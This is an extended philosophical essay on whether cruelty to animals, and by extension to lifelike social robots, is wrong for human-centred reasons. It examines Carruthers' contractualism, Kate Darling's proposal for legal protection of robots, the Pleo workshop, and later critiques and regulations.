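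His appeal to Scanlon is stronger. Women would veto a rule that favoured men, which explains why sex is irrelevant without assuming it from the start. None of the people agreeing on the rules has the same reason to veto one that favours humans over dogs. But babies, like dogs, take no part in the agreement, so they couldn't veto a rule that left them out.

Other contractualists would change the test for who can join the contract. Swanson (2011), in *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, concludes that contractualism gives animals full moral status. Swanson draws on work by C. Tucker and C. MacDonald, who define a contracting agent by three characteristics that animals possess. Carruthers could reply that a creature unable to consider a rule cannot agree to one, but that would make it even harder for him to account for babies, who cannot consider rules either.

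### Babies, the senile and the severely disabled

Philosophers call this problem the argument from marginal cases. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, if we may deny direct moral status to animals, we may also deny it to infants, senile people and people with severe cognitive disabilities, whose abilities may be no greater. Since we may not deny it to these humans, we may not deny it to animals either. Carruthers accepts that these humans are not rational agents, but argues that the contractors would still give them full moral status.

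Carruthers first rejects two easy ways for the contract to protect children and senile people. Rawls had his contractors choose on behalf of family lines, which would protect everyone's children, but Scanlon's contractors know their own circumstances, and some know they will never have children. Contractors might protect senile people because they could become senile themselves. Carruthers replies that many people say they would rather be killed quickly than live like that. He also doubts that someone who has lost all his memories, desires and traits of character is still the same person. If he isn't, a contractor has no selfish reason to protect whoever is left.

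His own first argument is a slippery-slope argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or mild senility from severe. If only rational agents had rights, unscrupulous people could keep moving the line to exclude anyone they thought deviant or stupid. A philosopher might answer that rights grow with rationality, but the contractors need rules that ordinary people can apply without abusing them. Anyone can tell a human from an animal, so Carruthers thinks a line drawn there is safe.

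The later essay relies mainly on social stability. People love their children and ageing parents about as deeply as they love anything. If infants had only the protection the law gives to property, the state could use them in painful experiments as long as it compensated their parents. Parents would fight back, and contractors who want peaceful cooperation would foresee this.

Carruthers uses the example of a man stuck in a mine to show how a child differs from a possession. Someone's cherished Mercedes blocks the only way out, and it will be five days before the owner moves it. The man may destroy the car to get out, even if his life isn't in danger. No parent could calmly accept the same reasoning about a child.

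One objection is that many stable societies have practised infanticide, and some Inuit groups are said to have left old people to die in the snow. Carruthers replies that religion and custom held these societies together, whereas modern people must be able to defend their rules in open discussion. Most of these communities were also close to starvation. They may have recognised the moral status of those they let die, much as a rescuer who gives up because the current is too strong still recognises the moral status of the person drowning.

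Many people love their pets too, but Carruthers doubts that attachment to pets is part of human nature, and he thinks it is rarely as deep. Most people would give up a cat that threatened a child's life by causing severe allergic reactions. Animal activists have sometimes turned to violence, which certainly threatens stability. Carruthers discounts this because the activists act on a moral belief, and the contractors are not allowed to take moral beliefs for granted.

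Norcross tests both arguments by imagining a birth defect that causes severe cognitive disability, turns the skin green and prevents any emotional bond between parents and child. Nobody would riot over these children or confuse them with anyone else, so neither argument seems to protect them. Norcross says a theory on which moral status could depend on skin colour and on being loved does not deserve to be taken seriously.

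Carruthers replies in *Contractualism and Character*, another chapter of the book, that people with severe disabilities have human bodies and cry out in pain as other people do, so anyone who learned to ignore their suffering would probably become worse at responding to everyone else's. This might be true even if their skin were green. Norcross's example remains uncomfortable because the reply may well secure rights for the green children, but for the benefit of other people.

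### Astrid's cat and her grandfather

Even if contractualism can include every human being, it still has to explain why people should not torture cats. Carruthers imagines turning a corner in a city and finding teenagers about to set fire to a cat they have soaked in kerosene. He says that being unable to condemn them would count heavily against a moral theory.

Carruthers considers whether people who mistreat animals wrong those who would be upset by it. He compares animals with fine old buildings, whose owners may have a duty not to deface them because the public cares about them. This would explain why human needs override the duty, since an owner may alter the building if he has nowhere else to live. But it covers only what happens in public. We can tell people who are upset by the thought of strangers' sex lives that they need not think about it, and in *Contractualism and Animals* Carruthers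 at first gives the same reply to people upset by factory farms.

To remove the public altogether, Carruthers invents Astrid, a rich woman tired of life on Earth who leaves in a private rocket that will carry her out of the solar system, with no radio and no way back. She takes a cat and the *Mona Lisa*, which she legitimately owns. Years later, out of boredom, she uses the painting as a dartboard. Carruthers regrets this but doesn't think she has done anything wrong, because nobody else was ever going to see the painting again. Then she ties up the cat and throws darts at it instead, which he thinks is clearly wrong. Neither act upsets anyone, so distress to animal lovers cannot explain the difference.

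Astrid is a harder case than the man who tortures his own cat in secret. The man may still go on to hurt someone, but Astrid will never meet another person, so her cruelty cannot lead her to harm other people. Carruthers concludes that her act is wrong because of what it shows about her character, and he offers two more cases to show that we already judge acts this way.

In one example, Astrid has also brought her grandfather, who dies during the journey. Out of boredom, she cuts up his body and feeds it to the cat. He had often said that he didn't care what happened to his corpse, so she violates no right of his, and nobody will ever find out. Carruthers thinks the act is still wrong, because it shows contempt for her grandfather or for people in general.

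In the other case, Lazy Jane, a doctor at a medical conference, is having a drink in a hotel bar. A man collapses with what looks like a heart attack. Jane knows that dozens of other doctors can see him and will help, and she stays in her seat out of laziness. The others do help, so he is no worse off, and he had no special claim on Jane. Carruthers says she acts wrongly because she shows herself to be callous.

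Jane's case is less decisive than it looks, because a contractualist could fault her under an ordinary rule. If every doctor in the bar relied on the others, the man would die. The corpse example is more convincing, but it concerns an attitude toward a person. Carruthers explains that a corpse is an image of the dead person and that every human culture has some way of honouring its dead, but a cat is not an image of anybody. The two cases support the expressive claim, but they don't show that hurting a cat displays a bad attitude toward people.

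### Why the contractors care about character

According to Carruthers, even selfish contractors have reason to care about virtue as well as rules and punishments. He points out that people rarely consult rules before they act. They act from habit, on the spur of the moment, or under the influence of strong feelings. Besides agreeing on rules such as one against lying, contractors who know this will want everyone to develop dispositions that make good conduct likely, such as a love of honesty.

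They will also want people to help one another, and Carruthers argues that a simple rule cannot secure this. Suppose a man has lost his wallet and needs the bus fare home. If everybody had a duty to give it to him, he would receive far more than he needed. If the duty fell only on the first person who noticed his need and could help, people would not know whether they were the first. It is more sensible for everyone to agree to develop a general readiness to help when doing so requires little sacrifice.

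Anyone who doesn't develop a trait the contractors require has failed to do his share, even when the failure does no harm. Carruthers can therefore blame Astrid even though she has left human society for good. Like everyone else, she had a duty to become the kind of person others would want to live among, and leaving Earth does not cancel that duty. A trait's effects matter when the contractors decide which traits to require, not again each time someone judges an act.

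This gives Carruthers an answer to the case of Astrid and the cat. The contractors want people to respond readily to one another's suffering, and someone with that disposition will usually respond to a cat's suffering too, as a side effect. Astrid does not respond, and so shows an indifference that might have affected how she treated people, had there been any around. Carruthers judges her act by the expressive claim, but he counts cruelty as a vice because of the diagnostic claim, the psychological claim that cruel people are likely to hurt other people.

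A kind person who helps an injured dog feels sorry for it and acts for its sake. Carruthers does not think he should do it to become a better person. The contractors, however, want people to be kind because kind people treat one another well. Similarly, a museum might prefer guards who love the paintings because they are more watchful. The museum hires them for the sake of its visitors, but a guard who runs into a fire to save a canvas does it for the painting's sake. Carruthers reads Kant as making the same distinction, and so rejects the complaint that Kant wanted people to pity animals only for practice.

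Carruthers also uses the distinction to explain why so many people think animals have moral status. They rightly act for an animal's sake, and so come to believe, mistakenly in his view, that they owe it something. Boonin-Vail finds this inconsistent with what Carruthers says about babies. Carruthers holds that babies really have moral status, not merely that we should pretend they do, because for a contractualist, having moral status just means that contractors have good reason to grant it. But the contractors also have good reason to want people to treat animals as mattering for their own sake. Boonin-Vail argues that moral status must therefore be either real for both babies and animals or a useful illusion for both.

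In his *Reply* to the commentator Robinson, Boonin-Vail accepts that people might have fewer duties to animals than to babies, but insists that moral status does not come in degrees. Carruthers can still resist the comparison between animals and babies. The contractors want people to have a feeling toward animals, and someone can feel sorry for a dog, and act on it, without believing that the dog has rights. For babies they need a rule that assigns rights, because parents will not accept less. That difference seems real, though it depends on how parents feel rather than on anything about the babies.

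### How little the account forbids

Carruthers thinks it is wrong to make an animal suffer for no reason, for a trivial reason or for the pleasure of it. A driver who runs over a dog and leaves it howling because he is late for the hairdresser acts cruelly. Carruthers views painless killing differently. He says that when we feel sorry for someone who has died, we think of the plans that death cut short, and animals have no long-term plans. So someone unmoved by an animal's painless death need not be cruel.

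Whether an act shows cruelty also depends on the motive. Carruthers imagines a woman named Candy who lives with her grandfather in a Canadian cabin, where snow traps them for two months every winter. When he dies and the smell becomes unbearable, she cuts up his body to fit it through the only window that still opens. She does much the same thing as Astrid, but she could do it even if she had loved him deeply.

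Carruthers similarly argues that a person's attitudes to animal suffering and to human suffering can be independent of each other, an idea known as separability. He applies it to technicians who test detergents on animals and to farmhands whose work causes animals a great deal of pain. Their motive, earning a living, is not trivial. Even if years of this work leave them indifferent to animals' pain, he sees no reason to expect them to become less kind to people. He says people can easily keep the two attitudes apart because animals look and behave so differently from humans. In his view the most brutal butcher can be a loving parent, whereas Kant would have kept that butcher off a jury.

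Carruthers is less forgiving about hunting for sport. Someone who only enjoyed creeping up on deer could photograph them instead, so he suspects hunters also enjoy power and violent domination, which may make them treat people worse. Even so, he thinks saboteurs should not stop a hunt, because we don't normally force people to improve their characters before they have violated anyone's rights.

Carruthers grants that cheaper meat and new kinds of shampoo are trivial benefits. He still finds no direct objection to factory farming or product testing as practices, because he thinks only individuals can be cruel, and the people who do the work have respectable motives. Boonin-Vail accepts Carruthers' premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they imply that factory farming is wrong.

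He begins with the farmhands. Most people are choosing between jobs, not between a job and no income. If a similar job is available, a preference for the one that hurts animals is itself trivial. If there is no other job, the contractors can still ask whether they want an economy that offers this kind of work. Workers who only want a wage would be just as happy with other jobs, so only those who wanted to hurt animals would miss the old ones, and the contractors have no wish to encourage them.

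The customers are a bigger problem for Carruthers. Someone who orders meat lasagne instead of vegetable lasagne gains only a slightly nicer dinner, and animals suffer for it. Boonin-Vail argues that the customer isn't excused because he would hate to watch that suffering, just as a man who hires someone to murder his wife isn't excused because he is too squeamish to do it himself.

Robinson objects that contractors have less to fear from indifferent people than from brutal ones. Boonin-Vail agrees, but replies with Carruthers' own example of the driver who is late for an appointment. Carruthers already condemns this driver, and contractors would rather not have to depend on him for help.

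Boonin-Vail also revives the argument from distress. Behind the veil of ignorance, a contractor doesn't know whether he will be a diner who slightly prefers meat sauce to tomato or a person who cannot stop thinking about the farms. The second person has more to lose, so a cautious contractor will protect him, even if the farms are out of sight. The same reasoning would not justify banning gay sex in private, because a ban would harm gay people far more than permission would harm those who disapprove.

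Carruthers partly anticipates this. By the end of *Contractualism and Character* he concedes that distress about animals, unlike prudery, shows an admirable character, and that "don't think about it" is the wrong reply. He would reply instead, "If it upsets you, think about something more important." Millions of people are starving, he says, and concern for animals diverts moral energy from them, so society should try to "roll back" that concern. Boonin-Vail answers that campaigners spend so much energy on factory farming only because others defend it. If everyone agreed that it was wrong, he argues, opposing it would take no more campaigning than opposing murder does.

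The point about customers damages Carruthers' argument the most, because trivial motives are his own test of cruelty. He could reply that people buy lasagne without thinking about the animals and are kind to their families, which is probably true of most of them. But if kindness to one's family clears a customer of cruelty, it should also clear a man who is kind to his family and throws darts at his cat.

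### What a cruel act reveals

Carruthers thinks that hurting a cat reveals something about a person mainly because of how Western societies treat animals. Many people keep pets and treat them as honorary family members, and city dwellers seldom deal with any other animals. Parents use animals to teach morality, and a child's first moral lesson may be not to pull out the cat's whiskers. If someone raised this way tortures a cat, something has probably gone badly wrong in his upbringing.

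These claims do not hold in every society. Carruthers describes one in which people strangle a dog slowly because they believe it makes the meat taste better, and nobody connects this with the treatment of human beings. In his view, those people may not be cruel, but someone who did the same thing in London would be, even though the dog suffers equally in both places.

In the later essay, Carruthers says more explicitly that his account depends on this link. Cruelty to animals "must be psychologically and behaviorally linked" to cruelty to humans, so that there is roughly one vice of cruelty, which people can display toward either. He says the link probably depends on local culture. His evidence for it in Britain is that an officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals told him the charity has extensive records of people who were cruel to both. The farmhands and technicians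 of the 1992 book do not appear in the draft, and he mentions separability only when discussing other cultures.

The two versions do not strictly contradict each other. In *Contractualism on animals (2)*, a set of lecture notes, Carruthers says that attitudes to animals and to people are linked, especially in the West, but that a person can lose sympathy for animals without losing it for people. However, he needs the link to be strong when he condemns Astrid and weak when he excuses the technician. He distinguishes the two cases by motive, which amounts to predicting that people who hurt animals for a wage become less dangerous to other people than those who do it for fun. That could well be true, but he offers no evidence for it beyond the claim that human beings are discriminating.

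Carruthers may be right about most people, but Norcross asks what we would think if we learned that Mother Teresa had routinely tortured cats for fun. We would be dismayed that someone so compassionate toward people could be so callous toward animals, and Norcross says this is because we think such callousness is wrong in itself. We would not conclude that torturing cats must sometimes be all right, or that she had been a danger to people all along.

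Carruthers seems to have no grounds for criticizing her. She had all the sympathy for people that the contractors could ask for, so she had done her share. Her cruelty misleadingly suggested that she lacked this sympathy. He could say that the contractors require the general disposition and not just its results, but she had the disposition they care about, which is kindness to people.

His best answer draws on the later essay, where he treats Western attitudes to animals as a conventional part of morality. He compares such conventions to the American rule of driving on the right. A driver who crosses to the left on an empty road still breaks the rule, and Mother Teresa would likewise have broken a local rule of kindness even if she was no threat to anyone. This identifies something she did wrong, but most people think torturing a cat is far worse than a harmless traffic offence, and Carruthers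 set out to explain that conviction.

His wish to roll back concern for animals makes this harder still. If society followed his advice, parents would stop using cats to teach kindness, and cruelty to a cat would gradually stop being a sign of anything. On his account, the teenagers with the kerosene would then be doing nothing wrong, unless they upset a passer-by. Carruthers could reply that by then people would no longer think it wrong, so his theory would still agree with common sense. But the cat would be in just as much pain, and most people today would give that pain as their reason for stopping the teenagers.

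## Darling's proposal to protect social robots by law

A robot that cries out when someone kicks it feels no pain, so the argument for protecting it has to rest on reasons that concern people, as Kant's and Carruthers' arguments for sparing animals did. Kate Darling, then an intellectual property researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made such an argument in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She asked whether the feelings people project onto robotic companions could lead to limited legal protection, similar to animal abuse laws. She presented the paper at the We Robot conference in Miami, and it appeared in the book *Robot Law* in 2016.

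Darling left aside robots with humanlike minds, which she thought were a long way off. She was more interested in a detail from *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the novel behind the film *Blade Runner*. Its hero falls in love with an android that he knows is only pretending to love him back. Darling suggested that how people treat robots may depend more on what people feel than on anything inside the machine.

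### Why people grow attached to robots

A story about someone throwing an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, into a garbage can dismayed people on online message boards. In *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, a report of a talk Darling gave at the Berkman Center, Zuckerman lists three causes of such attachment to robots. People bond more strongly with physical objects than with images on a screen, and they respond to things that seem to move on their own and to machines that imitate the signs of emotion.

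Movement alone can make people feel sorry for a robot. The United States military once tested a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. Its designers had not tried to win sympathy for it. It looked like a stick insect and lost one of its six legs with each explosion. The colonel in charge stopped the exercise because he couldn't bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg, and he called the test inhumane.

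Designers of social robots try to encourage attachment. Darling cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who found that people become especially attached to a machine that seems to need their care. A child comforting a doll knows she is pretending and can stop when she likes, but her response to a robot that demands attention is less voluntary.

Understanding how a robot works doesn't seem to stop people from responding to it as if it were alive. Owners of AIBO, a robot dog, reported putting it out of the room while they changed clothes. Students at MIT hung a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot face that simulates emotion, because its expressions distracted them. Cynthia Breazeal, who built Kismet, felt "a sharp sense of loss" when she had to leave it behind. These anecdotes don't show how common such feelings are.

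### Horses, whales and kittens

Darling then argues that animal law already follows attachment of this kind. Many Americans oppose killing horses for meat, and their laws reflect this, although no biological difference between horses and cows justifies treating them differently. Early campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. People who object to someone holding a kitten by its tail may be thinking of the kitten's pain, but they may also dislike watching a reaction they associate with suffering. If society protects some animals because people care about them, whatever the animals' capacities, it may one day want to protect robots for the same reason.

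The horses, whales and kittens in these examples can all suffer, so attachment may only determine which sentient animals people protect. Flattery notes that animal protection laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient. Darling needs attachment to be enough by itself, and these examples cannot establish that. She expects this objection and says that many people will want to draw the line at something that doesn't suffer.

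### Respecting feelings and preventing cruelty

Darling offers two separate reasons for a law: legislators should respect what people feel about robots, and people who mistreat robots may carry the habit over to living things.

Darling's appeal to feelings depends on what law is for, a question she discusses in a passage reproduced in *Silicon Rights* (2012). If law is a social contract that records the rules most people want, legislators should act on a widespread wish to protect robots. If law is supposed to steer people toward the common good, legislators must first weigh the costs and benefits. Even then, she thinks there may be a practical reason to protect robots, because people may stop obeying the law or try to enforce justice themselves if it ignores their strong feelings. She doesn't predict anarchy over robots, but she thinks an easy change in the law might be worth making.

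In the Berkman talk, Darling added a more specific version of this argument. If a child or an elderly person loves a robot and can't reliably tell it from a living creature, someone who abuses the robot may also be abusing that person. This seems to me the strongest form of the appeal to feelings, since it identifies a victim. But it covers only robots that somebody loves, and doesn't protect a robot whose owner beats it alone at home.

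The argument about habits could cover that owner. Darling begins with a toddler kicking a robotic pet. The parents step in partly because the toy is expensive, but also because the child could easily equate kicking it with kicking a cat or another child. Parents can deal with this at home, and Darling suggests that a general law would set a standard elsewhere. She extends the argument to adults because they too may subconsciously blur the difference between alive and lifelike.

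Darling draws on Kant for support, writing that our actions toward non-humans "reflect our morality" and that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane. This treats cruelty as both a sign of a person's character and a cause of it. In her talk, Darling noted that some American states investigate for child abuse when they receive a report of animal abuse in a household, and she asked whether robot abuse might also be evidence of deeper problems. That possibility is a reason to take note of robot abuse, but not yet to forbid it.

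Darling also judges the act itself. When a woman told her that she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether this made her a bad person, Darling said yes. Tim Davies, an audience member at the Berkman talk, observed that this is virtue ethics, whereas the law generally forbids acts because of their consequences. His point is a serious obstacle to basing a statute on the expressive claim, because even if torturing a robot is vicious, legislators leave many private vices legal.

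### The Pleo workshop

In early 2013, Darling and Hannes Gassert ran a workshop at the Lift conference in Geneva to see how people react when asked to hurt a robot. They used Pleos, toy dinosaurs with green rubber skin and large eyes. Darling had owned one since 2008. When a friend held it up by the tail at her request, its tilt sensor made it squirm and whimper, and she soon asked him to put it down. She knew exactly what the toy's program was doing, but she found herself petting it to make it feel better.

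Darling (2021) describes the workshop in detail in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*. About 30 people aged roughly 25 to 40 divided into five groups, each with a Pleo. They played with the robots, named them and dressed them up for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, the organisers asked them to tie the Pleos to the table legs and take a coffee break. When the participants came back, the organisers told them the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment.

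Some participants tapped their Pleo lightly on the back. One woman swept hers into her arms, and another participant took out the batteries, sheepishly explaining that this would spare it the pain. Darling and Gassert then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected some people to say that a Pleo was only a robot, but everyone refused to hurt one.

The organisers improvised by offering to spare a group's Pleo if one of its members smashed another group's. A woman took the hammer, but stopped mid-swing and bent down to pet the dinosaur. Finally, the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots unless someone took the hatchet to one. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo and struck it on the neck several times until it stopped moving, while some others looked away.

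Darling says the workshop "wasn't science". Everyone went through the same sequence, so there was no comparison group. Andy Sellars, another member of the Berkman audience, suggested that people might react the same way to stuffed animals, and the workshop can't rule this out. An experimenter could have randomly chosen half the groups to receive stuffed dinosaurs, or to skip the naming and the fashion show. The participants also watched one another, so a few early protests may have made it awkward for anyone else to pick up the hammer. Darling mentions this possibility. She also mentions that people may have hesitated because the toys were expensive, though she thinks that unlikely.

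Nobody seems to have kept careful records of the numbers. Darling's book gives five Pleos, Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013) quotes her as saying there were four groups, and Zuckerman's report of her talk mentions six robots. The accounts agree that only one robot was destroyed.

An informal test on the radio programme *Radiolab* did include a comparison. Six children aged about seven or eight held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. A Furby is a furry talking toy that says "Me scared!" when someone turns it over. The children put the hamster down after about eight seconds on average and the Furby after about a minute. They held the Barbie for about five minutes, until their arms got tired. Six children are too few to settle anything, but the longer time for the Barbie suggests that they weren't just reluctant to hold toys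 upside down.

After the man destroyed the Pleo, Darling asked the participants whether the law should protect robots from abuse. Most said it would be completely ridiculous. Darling compares them to people who, early in the animal rights movement, opposed cruelty to animals but thought legal rules would go too far. The comparison may turn out to be apt, but the participants' answer counts against her appeal to feelings, because they had just refused to hit a toy and still didn't want a law about it.

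### From a moral argument to a statute

The argument about habits doesn't depend on what the public wants. In Flattery's formulation, its empirical premise is that people who regularly mistreat sentient-like robots become more likely to mistreat humans. Its moral premise is that people should avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat humans. Flattery assumes the moral premise, so the argument depends on the empirical one. For that premise to hold, robots must provoke moral reactions even in people who know that the machines feel nothing. Regularly suppressing those reactions must weaken them, and the weaker reactions must lead people to treat humans worse. The Pleo workshop offers some support for the first condition but none for the other two, because nobody there had the chance to get used to hurting robots.

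A law based on the indirect argument would stop me from beating even a robot I owned, just as cruelty laws stop people from beating their own dogs. Such a law might seem unnecessary, even if the argument is sound, because the law already forbids people to smash other people's belongings. Flattery replies that I may still break my own car windows, though not my neighbour's. The new law would also protect people from what I might become, while property law protects the owner from a loss.

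Legislators would have to decide which robots to cover. Darling suggests "an embodied object with a certain degree of autonomous behavior" designed specifically to interact socially with people. She admits that this definition might cover too much, and that it would also miss the mine-clearing robot, which people cared about although it wasn't designed to be sociable. Flattery's argument covers robots according to how sentient they seem, so it leaves out washing machines and most factory robots.

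Which robots the law should protect depends on its purpose. If the aim is to respect people's attachment to robots, a Roomba that a family has named and grown fond of has some claim to protection. If the aim is to prevent brutalization, the law should concentrate on machines that flinch and cry, even if nobody is fond of them. Either way, legislators would have to define "mistreatment" and perhaps the "death" of a robot. Darling thinks animal abuse law could help with many such questions, though she expects some difficult cases. An engineer who kicks a robot dog to test its balance would presumably need an exemption.

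Darling concedes that the state would have to pay for enforcement and that owners would lose some control over their property. Companies might also make fewer social robots and do less research. But she also considers that protection could instead make the robots more valuable and speed up their spread. Faster spread would be a drawback for those who worry that social robots lead people to stop caring about the difference between real and fake.

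Another drawback Darling raises is that companies could exploit people's attachment to robots. Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, an interview with Darling, recounts Woody Hartzog's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a cute face that coughs and tells its owner it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Darling replies that consumer protection law should deal with such tricks before companies learn to build more convincing robots. A law against mistreating robots could make this trick more effective if owners came to think the law required them to keep the machine running.

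Flattery also considers the worry that the moral premise would justify banning far too much. Having more than a drink or two can make people more likely to treat others badly, and so can stressful work such as policing. If raising that risk were enough to justify a ban, the state would have to ban these as well. Flattery answers that the argument concerns only the most lifelike robots, and that deciding how much morality to legislate is a difficulty for many moral principles. This is true, but it doesn't settle where a legislator should stop. The usual way to decide would be to compare the harm a ban prevents with the burden it imposes. A ban on beating robots would be a very small burden for most people, but nobody knows how much harm it would prevent, so the comparison can't yet be made.

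Darling calls protections of this sort "second-order rights". Some philosophers object that they aren't really rights, because the robot has no claim of its own. Flattery thinks this objection is misplaced. The argument for these protections starts from the premise that robots have no moral status, so failing to give them any is not a flaw in it.

### Building fewer robots that seem to feel

Flattery's own doubt about robot rights is more damaging. Kant had to take the existence of dogs as given, but people can choose whether to make robots. If lifelike robots endanger humans by giving people something to be cruel to, it would be safer to build fewer of them than to pass a law protecting the source of the danger. Flattery adds that building fewer would also avoid a contentious change in the law.

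Flattery therefore proposes a rule called "Minimize Sentient Appearance": other things being equal, designers should make the robots that people deal with seem as little sentient as possible. Margaret Boden and colleagues had proposed a similar rule, that a robot's machine nature should be transparent so that nobody can use the illusion of feeling to exploit vulnerable people. A robot dog with a clear panel showing its circuits would satisfy Boden's rule but not Flattery's, because people who can see the circuits may still react when the dog whimpers.

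The rule applies to machines whose appearance provokes reactions that people can't help, not to everything that people might treat as alive. Flattery doesn't blame the designers of the rocks that people kept as pets in the 1970s, for example. Other reasons can outweigh the rule. A robot may need some lifelike features to do useful work in health care, and Flattery allows that some robots might improve people's characters.

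This seems right as a reply to the argument about habits, and anyone who accepts that argument should prefer a dull robot to a protected one. It is less convincing against the appeal to feelings, because people who already love their AIBO want others to leave it alone, not to have fewer robots like it in the world.

### Darling's later view

By 2021, Darling had become more cautious about the argument she borrowed from Kant. In *The New Breed* she says she wants rules based on evidence rather than intuition about whether robots change how people behave. She notes that a link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people doesn't show that one causes the other. Violence against lifelike robots might harden people, or it might give them a harmless outlet. By then she had run a laboratory study with toy insects on whether people empathize with robots, but it didn't test whether hurting robots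 changes how people treat one another.

Her reading of history also made her wary. She told Selinger that animal campaigners in the 1800s adopted the brutalization claim because they couldn't persuade the public to protect animals for the animals' own sake. They had no evidence for it, and it caught on partly through prejudice against the working class, whom respectable people accused of beating their animals. The claim could still be true, but its popularity isn't evidence for it.

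Darling now predicts that people will pass laws against violence toward some lifelike robots, much as they protect some animals and eat others. When Selinger asked whether arbitrary reactions to cuteness would determine which robots the law protects, she said yes, and added, "I'm not saying it's the best path." In 2012 she had treated public feeling as a possible reason for legislation, but by 2021 she was mainly using it to predict what legislators would do.

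Darling doesn't think people are foolish to feel sorry for robots. Some critics say this wastes compassion that should go to human beings. She answers that parents don't love their first child less when they have a second. In her view, people who refuse to hit a toy dinosaur are showing an instinct to be kind.

### Laws on humanoid robots and childlike dolls

Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in 2017, but Flattery leaves open whether the country takes that citizenship seriously. More recent rules aim to protect people from robots. In August 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, unanimously approved a resolution on commercial humanoid robots. Its requirements include permits and emergency kill switches, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026).

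China's industry ministry published a draft ethics standard for humanoid robots in December 2026. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) reports that the draft would limit "excessive emotional companionship". Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026) reports that robots would regularly remind users that they aren't human, and that users could turn off the emotional modes with one click.

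The reminders resemble Boden's rule, but they will do little to change people's reactions if Flattery is right that people react to lifelike behaviour whatever they believe about it. The switch is closer to Flattery's rule because it removes the behaviour, but only for users who choose to press it. The ministry says it worries that distorted emotional bonds threaten people's dignity and wellbeing, so it is trying to prevent too much affection for robots, whereas Darling's law would prevent cruelty. The ministry also wants companies to keep essential companionship functions free of paywalls, which suggests that it doesn't want robots to become mere appliances.

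Laws on childlike sex dolls rely much more directly on the argument about habits. In June 2018, the US House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act, which would have banned the import and interstate transport of such dolls and robots, but the Senate never voted on it. Its findings included a correlation between owning the dolls and possessing child pornography, along with claims that the dolls lead to rape and make sex between adults and children seem normal. The bill therefore made both the diagnostic claim and the brutalization claim, though the correlation can't establish the causal claims. Germany has banned even the possession of such dolls since 2021, partly out of concern that using them lowers people's inhibitions about abusing real children.

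These measures don't protect the dolls. German law forbids owning one, but under a law like Darling's, burning one could itself be an offence. Legislators who feared that a lifelike object would corrupt its users chose to keep it away from them, as Flattery's argument recommends.

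## Whether an argument about animals carries over to robots

Darling wrote that Kant's case against cruelty to animals "logically extends" to robotic companions. The philosopher Susan Anderson, whom Flattery also quotes, thinks the case gets stronger the more a machine resembles a human being. She would require people to treat a machine respectfully if there is "any chance" that treating it roughly would make them behave worse toward one another. But most people know that a dog yelps because it is in pain, while a robot yelps because someone programmed it to. Kant never had to consider whether his argument would apply to something that only appears to be hurt.

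### Pain and the signs of pain

The obvious objection is that animals suffer and robots don't. David Levy, an early writer on love between people and robots, called this "an extremely important difference" and concluded that animal rights were not a sound model for robot rights. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that the comparison misleads people about the moral status of robots, legal liability, and how the treatment of robots affects the treatment of people. They grant that robots and animals can both help people and that people become attached to both, but they think the capacity to suffer matters far more than these similarities.

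This is a good objection to the claim that today's robots have moral status. Flattery answers that it misses the indirect argument, because the dog's suffering was never Kant's reason for sparing the dog. Kant worried about the person who sees the dog flinch and keeps kicking, and a robot dog can also flinch. In Flattery's example, someone who habitually kicks strays becomes less reluctant to cause pain or even to watch it.

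Flattery is right about the logic, but the objection still gives a reason for caution. Most people who like Kant's argument about dogs already believe that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. They may accept Kant's psychological claim without much scrutiny because it leads to a conclusion they already hold. They have no such independent reason in the case of robots, so the psychological claim has to be convincing on its own.

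In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher disputes much of what Johnson and Verdicchio say about suffering. He agrees, however, that the comparison with animals is probably unnecessary for deciding whether cruelty to robots carries over to people. That question has to be answered with evidence about robots, whose effect may differ from that of animals or violent video games.

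### Knowing that nothing hurts

*Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (Sweeney, 2022) focuses more on what people believe about robots. People think an animal's cries come from pain, but they explicitly think a robot's cries don't. A man who kicks dogs may therefore get used to hurting things he believes can feel, whereas kicking robots gets him used to kicking things he believes can't feel, which he has probably already done with footballs.

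Levy rejected the comparison with animals but thought people should treat robots well to set a good example. Children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to accept treating people that way. Sweeney replies that children also see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes, and they don't conclude that hitting people is fine. They would draw that conclusion from seeing a robot hit only if they already thought of robots as like people in some way. A robot that cries when hit is more likely than a laptop to seem like a person to them, which is presumably why Levy worried about robots.

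Sweeney calls her own account of how people see social robots "fictional dualism". On this account, a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. Its designers suggest the character and its users fill in the details. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa is pitying a character with frustrated wishes, much as he might pity someone in a film. People leave the cinema in tears and laugh about it a few minutes later. Sweeney expects distress at a damaged robot to fade in the same way, but distress at seeing a living thing hurt to linger.

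She also considers whether people could practise violence on robots. A robot that teaches self-defence might be weighted to respond to blows as a person would, but a student who has fought only the robot will find a human opponent entirely different, because the robot has no warm skin, sweat or blood. Sweeney says fighting it would feel more like fighting a standard lamp. She concedes that engineers might one day remove the physical differences, but thinks an emotional difference may remain as long as the student believes the robot can't feel pain. In her view, we have more reason to fear someone who kills an insect without a thought than someone who needlessly damages a robot.

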